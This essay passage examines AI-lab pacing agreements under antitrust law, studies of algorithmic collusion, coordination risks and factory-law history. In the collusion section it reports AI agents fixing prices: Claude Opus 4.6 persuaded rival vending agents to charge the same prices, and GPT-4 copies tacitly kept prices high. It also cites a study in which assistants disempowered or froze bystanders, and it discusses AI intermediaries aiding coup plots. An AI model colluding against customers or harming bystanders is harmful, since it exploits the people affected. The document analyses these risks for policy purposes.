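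In November, four nonprofit groups sued the same companies and Meta for the opposite reason. They want a California court to stop all five from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Such an order would restrict every defendant at once, so none would need an agreement with its rivals.

### How competition law treats safety agreements

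The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn price-fixing without considering whether it did any good. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation.

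Safety has failed as an antitrust defence before. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids were dangerous, because the argument amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, and only Congress could act on such a claim. The case for a pacing agreement is also that competition is doing harm. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may bar courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

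European Union law leaves more room for protective agreements. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

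In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among companies that made most of the washing machines sold in Europe. The companies had agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models. Buyers lost some cheap models, but the Commission expected them to recover the extra purchase cost through lower electricity bills, and it estimated the benefit to society at more than seven times that cost.

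In 2021, however, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros over a pact with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The carmakers knew how to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on it. They had in effect set a maximum standard, whereas the washing-machine companies had set a minimum. A pacing agreement sets a maximum speed to secure a minimum level of safety, so its wording matters. "No release until outside evaluators have completed these tests" is easier to defend than "no release before March", because a company that tests faster can still release sooner.

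Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that, in return for the exemption, companies publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Customers would lose some competition at the frontier but gain some just behind it. However, nobody can recall a published model, so attaching the same condition to an agreement on delegation would give capable models to everyone who refused to join.

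Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, compared the combination of regulation and an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use it to keep newcomers out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's head of competition enforcement, was more welcoming, offering to meet any company with a specific concern and alluding to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy doesn't settle whether they may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

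Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but saw some use in official guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not have stopped the September lawsuit, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Congress could protect companies more fully. Under an existing law on joint research, ventures that register with the government owe only the actual losses they cause, instead of triple. Holland & Knight thinks that law would only partly cover a pacing agreement.

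### Prices that rise without an agreement

These laws depend on finding an agreement, but pricing software may be able to collude without one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm first tried prices at random, then gradually favoured those that earned most. It had the previous round's prices but could not send messages, and nobody told it to cooperate. With two sellers, the algorithms earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The figure was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

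When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. The insurers used the same temporary retaliation to protect human review.

The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would take almost five years to play 500,000 rounds. Abada and Lambin (2023) also found that such algorithms can end up at high prices because they haven't explored enough alternatives, rather than because they have learned a clever strategy. Customers overpay either way, but if the cause is too little exploration, a regulator could fix it by requiring more.

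Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices, which is the study's weak point. In the 2020 version, margins in markets with two stations rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. The increase took about a year to begin. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just managing each station better.

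Language models can keep prices high without years of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They told the models to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet prices settled well above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions added that undercutting a rival usually wins sales. The models' written plans included avoiding price wars.

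Newer models have also fixed prices openly. In a simulation that the company Andon Labs described in February 2026, AI systems ran competing vending machines, and each was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its three rivals and persuaded them to charge the same prices, including $3 for a bottle of water.

A shop that asks its AI for profit and gets it has no alignment problem, so better alignment will protect customers only if the shop wants to protect them. Inspectors could test the software by feeding it a false report of a rival's price cut and checking whether it retaliates. A similar problem arises when competitors share one adviser. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents to them. RealPage agreed in 2025 to limit its use of recent private data. The banks'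 confidential AI mediator would also receive both rivals' secrets and suggest terms to each, so a court might see little difference between it and RealPage's software.

### Deals at everyone else's expense

Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group plot a coup. Suppose a colonel needs ten officers to join him and must ask each in person. If each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. A confidential AI intermediary could ask all ten hypothetically and reveal names only if enough were willing. This would make asking much less risky for the colonel, and also for citizens finding out whether enough of their neighbours would join a protest.

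Leaders who already hold power could use an enforceable agreement to take their citizens' wealth without a coup. Suppose the leaders of two countries each own 10 units of wealth and their citizens own another 80 in total. Both leaders would gain from a deal that gave them 50 each. An aligned AI delegate that worked for a leader personally could recommend the deal, and a joint AI enforcer could make it permanent. Defenders of such an enforcer concede that if the AIs are loyal to leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everyone else's property.

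Forethought still expects some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society can use them to organise against abuses. Large groups may gain more than small ones. Suppose four companies overcharge 10 million customers by 12 a year each. The companies can already coordinate easily because there are only four of them. Fighting back would take 15 worth of each customer's time, so nobody does it. If AI agents reduce that to 1, the customers can sue or switch together, for a net gain of 110 million in the first year.

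This works only if the customers' agents are good enough and can find out what happened. In Anthropic's office market, people with a weaker agent got worse deals and didn't notice. The companies also hold the records that would prove collusion, and may supply the AI that their customers use to look for it. Subsidies would help customers get better agents, and compulsory disclosure would help those agents find evidence. But Forethought points out that data open enough to expose a conspiracy can also help companies and governments spy on people, so making everything visible is not a solution.

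Organised outsiders also need something they can withhold. Customers can take their money elsewhere and unions can stop work, but workers whom AI has already replaced cannot put pressure on their former employer by striking.

### Whether people benefit or only their proxies

Duvenaud imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city of humans. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who loyally argue for them. Other people, companies and governments care only about their own growth and security. The representatives see the danger, but they earn less than people who have no monkeys to look after, and they slowly become a small, weak constituency. Companies bid enormous sums for the land, and the government taxes it. Even monkeys who own index funds eventually have to sell, and then the rent bankrupts them.

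Suppose the monkeys and their rivals start with equal wealth, which grows by 5 per cent a year for the monkeys and 8 per cent for the rivals. After 50 years the monkeys are about 11 times richer, but total wealth has grown 29-fold. If rents have kept pace with total wealth, the monkeys can no longer afford the forest. Better coordination among their representatives helps only if it closes the gap in growth or wins a law that protects the forest.

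The analogy assumes that loyalty to monkeys costs something every year. Greenblatt replied to the toy model of two teams that this cost could be tiny, and the same reply applies here. The analogy also assumes that nobody protects the monkeys' property from taxes and rising rents while they still have influence. Duvenaud admits that the scenario has many interacting parts.

Loyal assistants can also harm people they don't work for. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then measured the bystander's empowerment, which is how much its own moves affect the situation three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant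 that acted at random.

They tested 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to widen the user's options | Trained to pursue the user's apparent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
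| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's aim affected the harm more than its abilities did, at least once it could move any box, and greater ability did not always increase the harm. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant sometimes did harm by doing nothing, as when a bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

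They then trained an assistant to value the user's and the bystander's influence equally. The new assistant increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the earlier one had harmed the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The bystander had no assistant of its own, could not bargain and never adapted, so these experiments show what happens to people whom nobody represents, but not how much representation would help.

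Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models people who can bargain but are becoming unnecessary. People and AI divide one unit of resources. If people receive enough to keep working, the AI is fully productive. Without them it produces only a fraction θ as much from the same resources, so θ measures its independence. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. It will give up a share x only if

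1 − x > θ

because otherwise it does better alone. If people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before AI, a deal that leaves them there is possible only while θ is below 0.8. The AI's total output makes no difference, because it increases both sides of the comparison equally. At θ = 0.9 the AI would give up at most a tenth. People could get their fifth only if they could also impose costs worth more than a tenth of the AI's full output.

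The AI in this calculation is not aligned. Mohseni notes that if the AI does what its owners want, the owners take its place in the model, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. In the model, organising may also not help everybody. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. A group that alone controls something essential, such as chips, can keep its bargaining power long after other people have lost theirs.

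Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that people lose something if bargaining fails. The second assumption is false if the AI or its owners would leave other people's land and energy alone, because people would then keep what they had. If both assumptions hold, faster coordination helps ordinary people mainly while others still need them. After that, it mostly helps owners make deals with each other. People who want protection from those deals would have to secure it early, on terms that later owners can't easily undo.

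### A checklist for outsiders

Suppose four AI companies make two agreements. In the first, each company lets outside evaluators test a new frontier model, for up to 60 days, before using it to build the next one. In the second, the companies' AI delegates agree to charge 30 dollars a month for a subscription instead of 20.

| Question | Slowdown agreement | Price agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | The companies lose time, and subscribers wait longer for better models | 50 million subscribers pay an extra 6 billion dollars a year |
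| Who may join? | Any developer, on the same terms | The four companies, which lose customers if a newcomer charges less |
| What is public? | The text, the test results and every exception | Nothing |
| Can outsiders sue? | Yes, and they can read what the companies promised | Yes, but they must first discover the agreement |
| When does it expire? | After a year, unless a public authority renews it | When one of the companies cheats |

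The answers about cost need the closest look, because a slowdown can also be profitable. If each company spends 10 billion dollars on a training run every 120 days, adding a 60-day wait before each run cuts each company's annual spending from about 30 billion dollars to 20 billion. The public might still be safer, but the companies would have a reason to prolong the wait after the danger had passed. Requiring them to spend the savings on safety research or lower prices would remove most of that reason.

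An agreement can be collusive even if it is public. The National Society of Professional Engineers published its ban on price bidding in its code of ethics. Small developers can also be shut out of an agreement that anyone may join. If evaluators charge $50 million per model, a small developer can't afford to take part, so the large companies should pay for its tests.

Companies will say that they can't sign anything while subscribers can sue them for triple damages. Congress could limit damages to actual losses for agreements that the companies publish and register, and still let outsiders ask a court to strike down terms that safety doesn't require. This wouldn't protect the price agreement, because the companies would have to publish it, and a court would then strike it down.

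## How factory laws, labour standards and trade rules curbed competition

Two centuries ago, some British mill owners said they disliked making children work through the night but could not afford to stop while their rivals continued. In 1831 the MP John Hobhouse told Parliament that the "large and respectable" mills could not compete unless it banned night work in the small ones. Two banks face the same problem if they want to keep their loan officers but fear that a third won't keep its own.

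Some of these owners also had a self-interested reason to want a law. In 1835, the share of children in the workforce was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones (Nardinelli, 1980, *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*). A limit on child labour therefore cost owners of steam-powered mills less than it cost many of their competitors. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that this difference explained much of the support for factory law.

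### Britain learns to write an enforceable limit

There was almost nobody to enforce the first factory laws. An Act of 1802 relied on local magistrates to appoint inspectors, and many didn't. An Act of 1819 set a minimum age of nine in cotton mills, but magistrates could inspect a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that it was breaking the law. There were two prosecutions in the next six years.

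In the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament acknowledged that mills had evaded earlier laws partly because there were no proper inspectors. The Act covered most textile mills driven by steam or water. It banned work by children under nine, limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and 48 a week, and barred everyone under 18 from working at night or for more than 12 hours a day. Lace mills were exempt. Silk mills could hire children under nine and work those under 13 for ten hours a day, although Nardinelli points out that no other textile industry relied so heavily on children.

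Parliament appointed four inspectors, who could enter any working mill by day or night and question people under oath. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* says they had 4,000 mills to cover. An inspector with 1,000 mills who visited three a day, six days a week, would have needed more than a year to see them all. His assistants could enter the schoolroom and the office, but not the rooms where the children worked. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle says fines were low compared with what employers and families earned from a child's work. So a mill owner who broke the law was unlikely to be caught and had little to lose if he was.

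According to Harbor's *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850*, manufacturers themselves had suggested inspectors. Campaigners for a ten-hour day opposed the idea because they expected the inspectors to work for the manufacturers, but the inspectors went on to report abuses and press for stricter laws.

The inspectors' first difficulty was finding out children's ages. Many families had no proof of age, so a doctor had to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. A sturdy child of seven might pass, and some doctors were careless or dishonest. The Manchester inspector therefore accepted certificates only from doctors he had approved, and the other inspectors copied him.

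Working hours were harder to check. The law capped each child's hours but did not set start and finish times, so owners could split a child's shift and keep the child at the mill for 15 hours. Inspectors could see whether a mill was running, but not how long any one child had worked. An inspector quoted in *Factory bill*, a history of the legislation, complained that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other." In January 1839 the inspector Leonard Horner reported in *Inspectors of Factories* that workers as well as owners were evading the law.

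Parliament closed the gaps one at a time. In 1844 it limited most young children to half a day's work, with school in the other half, extended the law to women, and let the inspectors' assistants enter the workrooms. It also took away the inspectors' power to make rules and act as magistrates (vLex, *Factories Act 1844*). In 1847 it limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day, but owners again used staggered shifts, which even inspectors disagreed about. An MP quoted in Hansard in 1850 said that a former inspector, Stuart, had approved of the shifts in his district, while Horner had criticised them. Later that year Parliament required women and teenagers to work only between six in the morning and six in the evening. After 17 years, an inspector could prove a violation just by finding a woman at her machine at seven in the evening.

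In the 1860s pottery manufacturers asked Parliament to regulate them too. They employed thousands of children, some carrying clay into stoves heated to 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more. Hansard's *Bill 55 second reading* records that the employers deplored the harm to the children's health but said they could not prevent it by agreement among themselves, because only some of them would join. One MP said factory law protected "the good manufacturer against the bad".

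The employers still disagreed with the government about the rule. Many wanted to ban work before the age of ten and allow longer days after that, as in the mines, while the government wanted half-days from the age of eight. The law on mines let boys of ten and eleven work underground if a "competent schoolmaster" certified that they could read and write, but almost any teacher counted as competent. Where mine owners did turn boys away, many of the boys found jobs in trades the law didn't cover instead of going to school.

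### Whether the law or the machines reduced child labour

The 1833 Act may have caused only part of the fall in child labour that followed it. Inspectors' reports show that the number of children under 13 in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, or from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent of the workforce. But Nardinelli argued that the decline had started decades earlier, as machines improved and wages rose. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, also found that the share of children in cotton mills fell before there was an effective law. Early mills had relied on children because adults without factory experience were not very productive, but those children grew up into experienced adults.

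Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, questioned whether Nardinelli's economic model suited the early industrial economy. His figures have also been disputed. In *Child labour and industrialization*, You and Tertzakian (2025) traced children from the records of two cotton firms to the 1851 census and found that the census had missed about a third of them. After correcting the cotton figures, they estimate that 58,000 children under 13 still worked in textiles, or 72,000 if the census undercounted the other textile trades as badly. They conclude that neither the early Acts nor better machines quickly reduced child labour in factories.

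The comparison with the inspectors' 33,000 isn't exact, because the census also counted children who did textile work outside factories. The two firms were also unusually large. At one of them, the Strutt mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 18 per cent in 1838 to 22 per cent in 1841, then fell to 11.5 per cent in 1844. You and Tertzakian suggest that large firms could more easily pay for schools and organise shifts. The law might therefore have driven children out of small mills while large ones kept them. At the other firm, Quarry Bank, better machines removed the need for children in one kind of spinning, but the firm employed them in winding and carding as it grew.

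The share of textile workers under 13 later rose again, from 4.7 per cent in 1838 to 10.4 per cent in 1869 according to a series Tuttle cites, although the law was in force throughout. The law mostly limited hours, so employers could obey it while hiring more children for half a day each. The case that the Acts shortened the working day is stronger than the case that they removed children from the mills.

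### American states undercutting one another

In the United States, a state that tightened its child labour law risked losing business to states that hadn't. By the early 1900s most Northern states had set a minimum age for factory work, often 14, while about a quarter of the workers in Southern cotton mills were under 16.

In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in the products of factories that employed children under 14, or that made 14- and 15-year-olds work more than eight hours a day or at night. Federal inspectors could enter at any time. A first offence could bring a fine of 200 dollars, and later ones could bring fines of up to 1,000 dollars and three months in prison. But Roland Dagenhart, whose sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, challenged the law, and in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four, nine months after it took effect.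 The majority held that Congress had no power to equalise competition between states.

Congress then tried a tax on companies that used child labour, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1922, and a constitutional amendment, which too few states ratified. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 again banned goods made with child labour from interstate trade. It generally set the minimum age at 16, allowed fines of up to 10,000 dollars, and added a national minimum wage so that states could not compete as easily through low adult wages. It exempted most farm work. The Court upheld the Act in 1941 and overruled its 1918 decision, 25 years after Congress first legislated.

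Most of the decline had already happened by then. The census recorded about 18 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 in paid work in 1910 and under 5 per cent in 1930, although changes in how and when it counted working children exaggerate the fall.

State laws don't seem to explain much of the early decline in child labour. *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (Moehling 1999) found that minimum-age laws adopted between 1880 and 1910 had little effect. A minimum age of 14 should reduce work among 13-year-olds but not among 14-year-olds, so Moehling compared how the gap in employment between the two ages changed in states with and without such a law. Later laws may have done more. Adriana Lleras-Muney (2002) found that laws on school attendance and work permits kept children in school longer between 1915 and 1939. Schools take attendance every day, so an attendance rule is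 easier to check than one that depends on a factory inspector's visit.

### A treaty without a penalty

In 1919 the new International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a convention that limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Each government inspected its own factories, and a government that failed to do so faced little more than criticism. Only 52 countries have ratified the convention, and Britain, Germany and the United States have not. France ratified it in 1927 on condition that Britain and Germany did too, so its commitment never took effect.

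France's condition would have been a sensible solution to an assurance game. It protected France from making a concession alone, but gave Britain and Germany no new reason to join. The eight-hour day spread anyway, mostly through national laws and union contracts. France and Germany had adopted it before the convention existed, when their governments feared strikes and revolution.

### Export quotas for better factories

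The United States used a reward instead of a penalty to encourage compliance with labour standards in Cambodia. In 1999 it limited clothing imports from Cambodia, but promised to raise the quota by up to 14 per cent a year, and later 18 per cent, if Cambodian clothing factories substantially complied with national labour law and international standards. The ILO sent inspectors and published their findings.

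The larger quota went to the whole country, so each factory had a reason to leave compliance to the others. If there were 200 factories of equal size, one that cheated would bear only half a per cent of the loss. At first the factories could choose whether to admit the inspectors. The government solved the problem by making inspection a condition of exporting.

The reward disappeared in 2005, when the worldwide system of clothing quotas ended and Cambodia had to compete with China and others on price. Inspections continued, but for some years the ILO stopped publishing results for individual factories. Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012) found that compliance then improved more slowly but did not fall back to its starting level. Foreign brands that cared about their reputations were still buying, and their suppliers complied more than other factories.

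### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within about three weeks, dozens of clothing brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations. They moved this fast partly because two companies had signed an earlier version in 2012.

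The Accord was a contract. Independent engineers inspected every factory that supplied the signatories, and the results were public. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They did this twice, and in 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million.

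More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord, which covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. By mid-2018 the factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections, though far fewer factories had completed every repair. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) found that working conditions in the industry improved after the disaster, but government reforms and other schemes contributed to that improvement alongside the Accord.

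Walmart, Gap and other American companies stayed out of the Accord and set up their own programme, which did not give unions the same power to enforce it. Neither scheme covered factories that supplied only other buyers. The Accord's definition of safety also left out boilers. Its engineers checked fire, electrical and structural safety, and in 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory they had inspected and killed 13 people.

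Brands also kept competing on price. Mark Anner, who studies labour in global supply chains, reported in 2018 that the prices brands paid Bangladeshi factories had fallen since the disaster. A supplier that had to pay for new fire doors while earning less per shirt had a reason to cut costs in ways the engineers didn't check, such as making employees work faster.

### Penalties for a single factory

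The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada took effect in 2020. Its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism lets the United States act against an individual Mexican factory that denies its workers the right to organise or bargain. After a complaint, American officials ask Mexico to investigate. If the two governments can't settle the case, a panel can inspect the factory and issue a ruling. The factory's exports can lose their low tariffs and, after repeated breaches, their access to the American market.

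The first case concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, where the existing union had allegedly interfered with a vote on its own contract. The workers voted again and rejected the contract in August 2021, then chose an independent union in February 2022. The new union won a pay rise of 8.5 per cent that May, little more than Mexican inflation at the time. By January 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times and had settled most cases without a panel.

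The number of cases shows that the mechanism is quick and that officials use it, but it doesn't measure how many other factories changed their behaviour to avoid a complaint. In 2024 the first panel to reach a decision, in a dispute over a Mexican mine, ruled that it had no jurisdiction. The mechanism also largely excludes factories that don't export. The United States, the stronger country, wrote a rule that mostly binds Mexico, which can bring a case against an American workplace only if US labour authorities have already issued an order against that workplace.

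### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Who had to comply | Independent inspectors | Cost of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Acts before 1833 | Textile mills, later only cotton mills | No | Almost nothing | Widespread evasion |
| British Acts, 1833–1850 | Most textile mills | Yes, but few | Small fines | Shorter hours; effect on numbers disputed |
| American state laws, 1880–1910 | Employers in one state | In some states | Varied | Little effect on child labour |
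| American law of 1916 | Producers selling across state lines | Yes | Fines, prison and lost sales | Struck down after nine months |
| Hours convention, 1919 | Countries that ratified | No | Criticism | Large competitors stayed out |
| Cambodian quotas | Clothing exporters | Yes | Lost exports | Better conditions until 2005, slower progress later |
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and their suppliers | Yes | Lost customers, or arbitration | Most known hazards repaired |
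| Rapid Response Mechanism | Mostly Mexican exporters | Partly | Lost tariff benefits | New votes and settlements at individual plants |

Employers supported failures as well as successes. Leading mill owners reportedly backed Hobhouse in 1831, but his law had no inspectors. Independent inspectors made more difference, but they needed penalties to enforce the rules. In the three most recent cases the penalty was lost business, which a buyer or a customs officer could impose without first taking a factory owner to court. The British inspectors had much weaker penalties and partly made up for this by telling Parliament, year after year, how owners were evading the law.

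The 1916 law had almost everything the others lacked, but Congress had no authority to pass it. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a court treated it as a cartel or ruled that the government had exceeded its powers.

A state or a large customer imposed most of these limits, and none came from competitors simply agreeing to restrain one another. The Accord comes closest, since its brands were rivals, but they gave unions the power to enforce it. That was wise, because a brand gains little by suing a competitor for neglecting a factory in Dhaka, while a union may have members who work there.

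The two banks could copy this. Many lenders sell their loans to investors, who could agree to buy only from banks whose officers really decide. The officers' union and a borrowers' organisation could then take any investor that broke the agreement to arbitration. A third bank would have to keep its officers or lose its buyers, even though it had never signed the agreement. The agreement would not affect a bank that keeps its loans, just as the Accord had no power over factories that sold to other brands.

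These are a few famous cases, so the pattern is only suggestive. Limits that failed early may have left few records, and several of the successes followed a disaster or a long campaign that would have changed employers' behaviour somewhat anyway.

### What carries over to AI delegation

Factory inspectors could see children working in a mill, but owners evaded limits on hours by using split shifts. A limit on delegating decisions to AI would be similarly hard to enforce, because an inspector can see that a bank is open but not whether a loan officer has made up her own mind.

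Aligned AI could offset much of this difference. The four British inspectors could not have reconstructed every child's day from the registers of 4,000 mills, but an AI auditor with honest records could compare every officer's decisions with the time she spent on them. Britain began registering births nationally in 1837, which in time gave inspectors better evidence of a child's age than a doctor's guess. Banks and ministries could similarly start keeping tamper-resistant decision logs now, before anyone has agreed on a limit.

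The second difference is that factories needed their workers. Most British mill workers could not vote in 1833, but they could strike, hold meetings and frighten the government. They also had their own reasons to protect children. According to a resolution from a public meeting in Leeds in 1831, cited by Harbor, limiting hours would create jobs for adult men. In Bangladesh the unions signed the contract, and in Silao the workers' votes decided the outcome.

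Aligned AI would make this worse. It could help a loan officer write a complaint or find others who shared it, but it would also let the bank keep operating without her if she went on strike. A limit that keeps many officers employed would at least preserve a group with a reason to defend the limit.

Workers won't always want the limit, though. Many potters petitioned against the 1864 law because they employed the boys themselves. Loan officers may be glad to hand dull files to an AI, and borrowers may prefer a one-minute answer from an AI to a slower one from a person.

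The third difference is time. Britain took 17 years to fix its rule on hours, and the United States took 25 to establish a lasting national limit on child labour. AI delegates could draft amendments in a night, but they could not have persuaded five judges in 1918 or made Southern states ratify a constitutional amendment. The Accord shows that buyers can act much faster than legislatures when a draft is ready and the harm is obvious, as it was after more than 1,100 people died in one morning. If people lose their influence over banks and ministries gradually, there may never be a single event that makes the harm obvious, although aligned AI could measure the loss and publish it every year.

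The most important difference may be that child labour laws became easier to keep as technology advanced, while a limit on delegation becomes harder to keep because the gain from cheating grows as AI gets better and cheaper each year. If Nardinelli and Galbi are even partly right, employers' need for young children was already falling when Parliament limited their work, and the American decline in child labour was mostly over by 1938.

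Suppose that ignoring their third draft saves each bank 4.2 million this year, and that the saving grows by 30 per cent a year. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 16.8 million to about 62 million in five years. Better inspections by AI could raise the chance of discovery to 95 per cent, which would bring the penalty back down to about 16.4 million. A deposit of 17 million would then be enough, but the chance of discovery could hardly rise further, so if the saving kept growing at the same rate, the deposit would be too small a year later.
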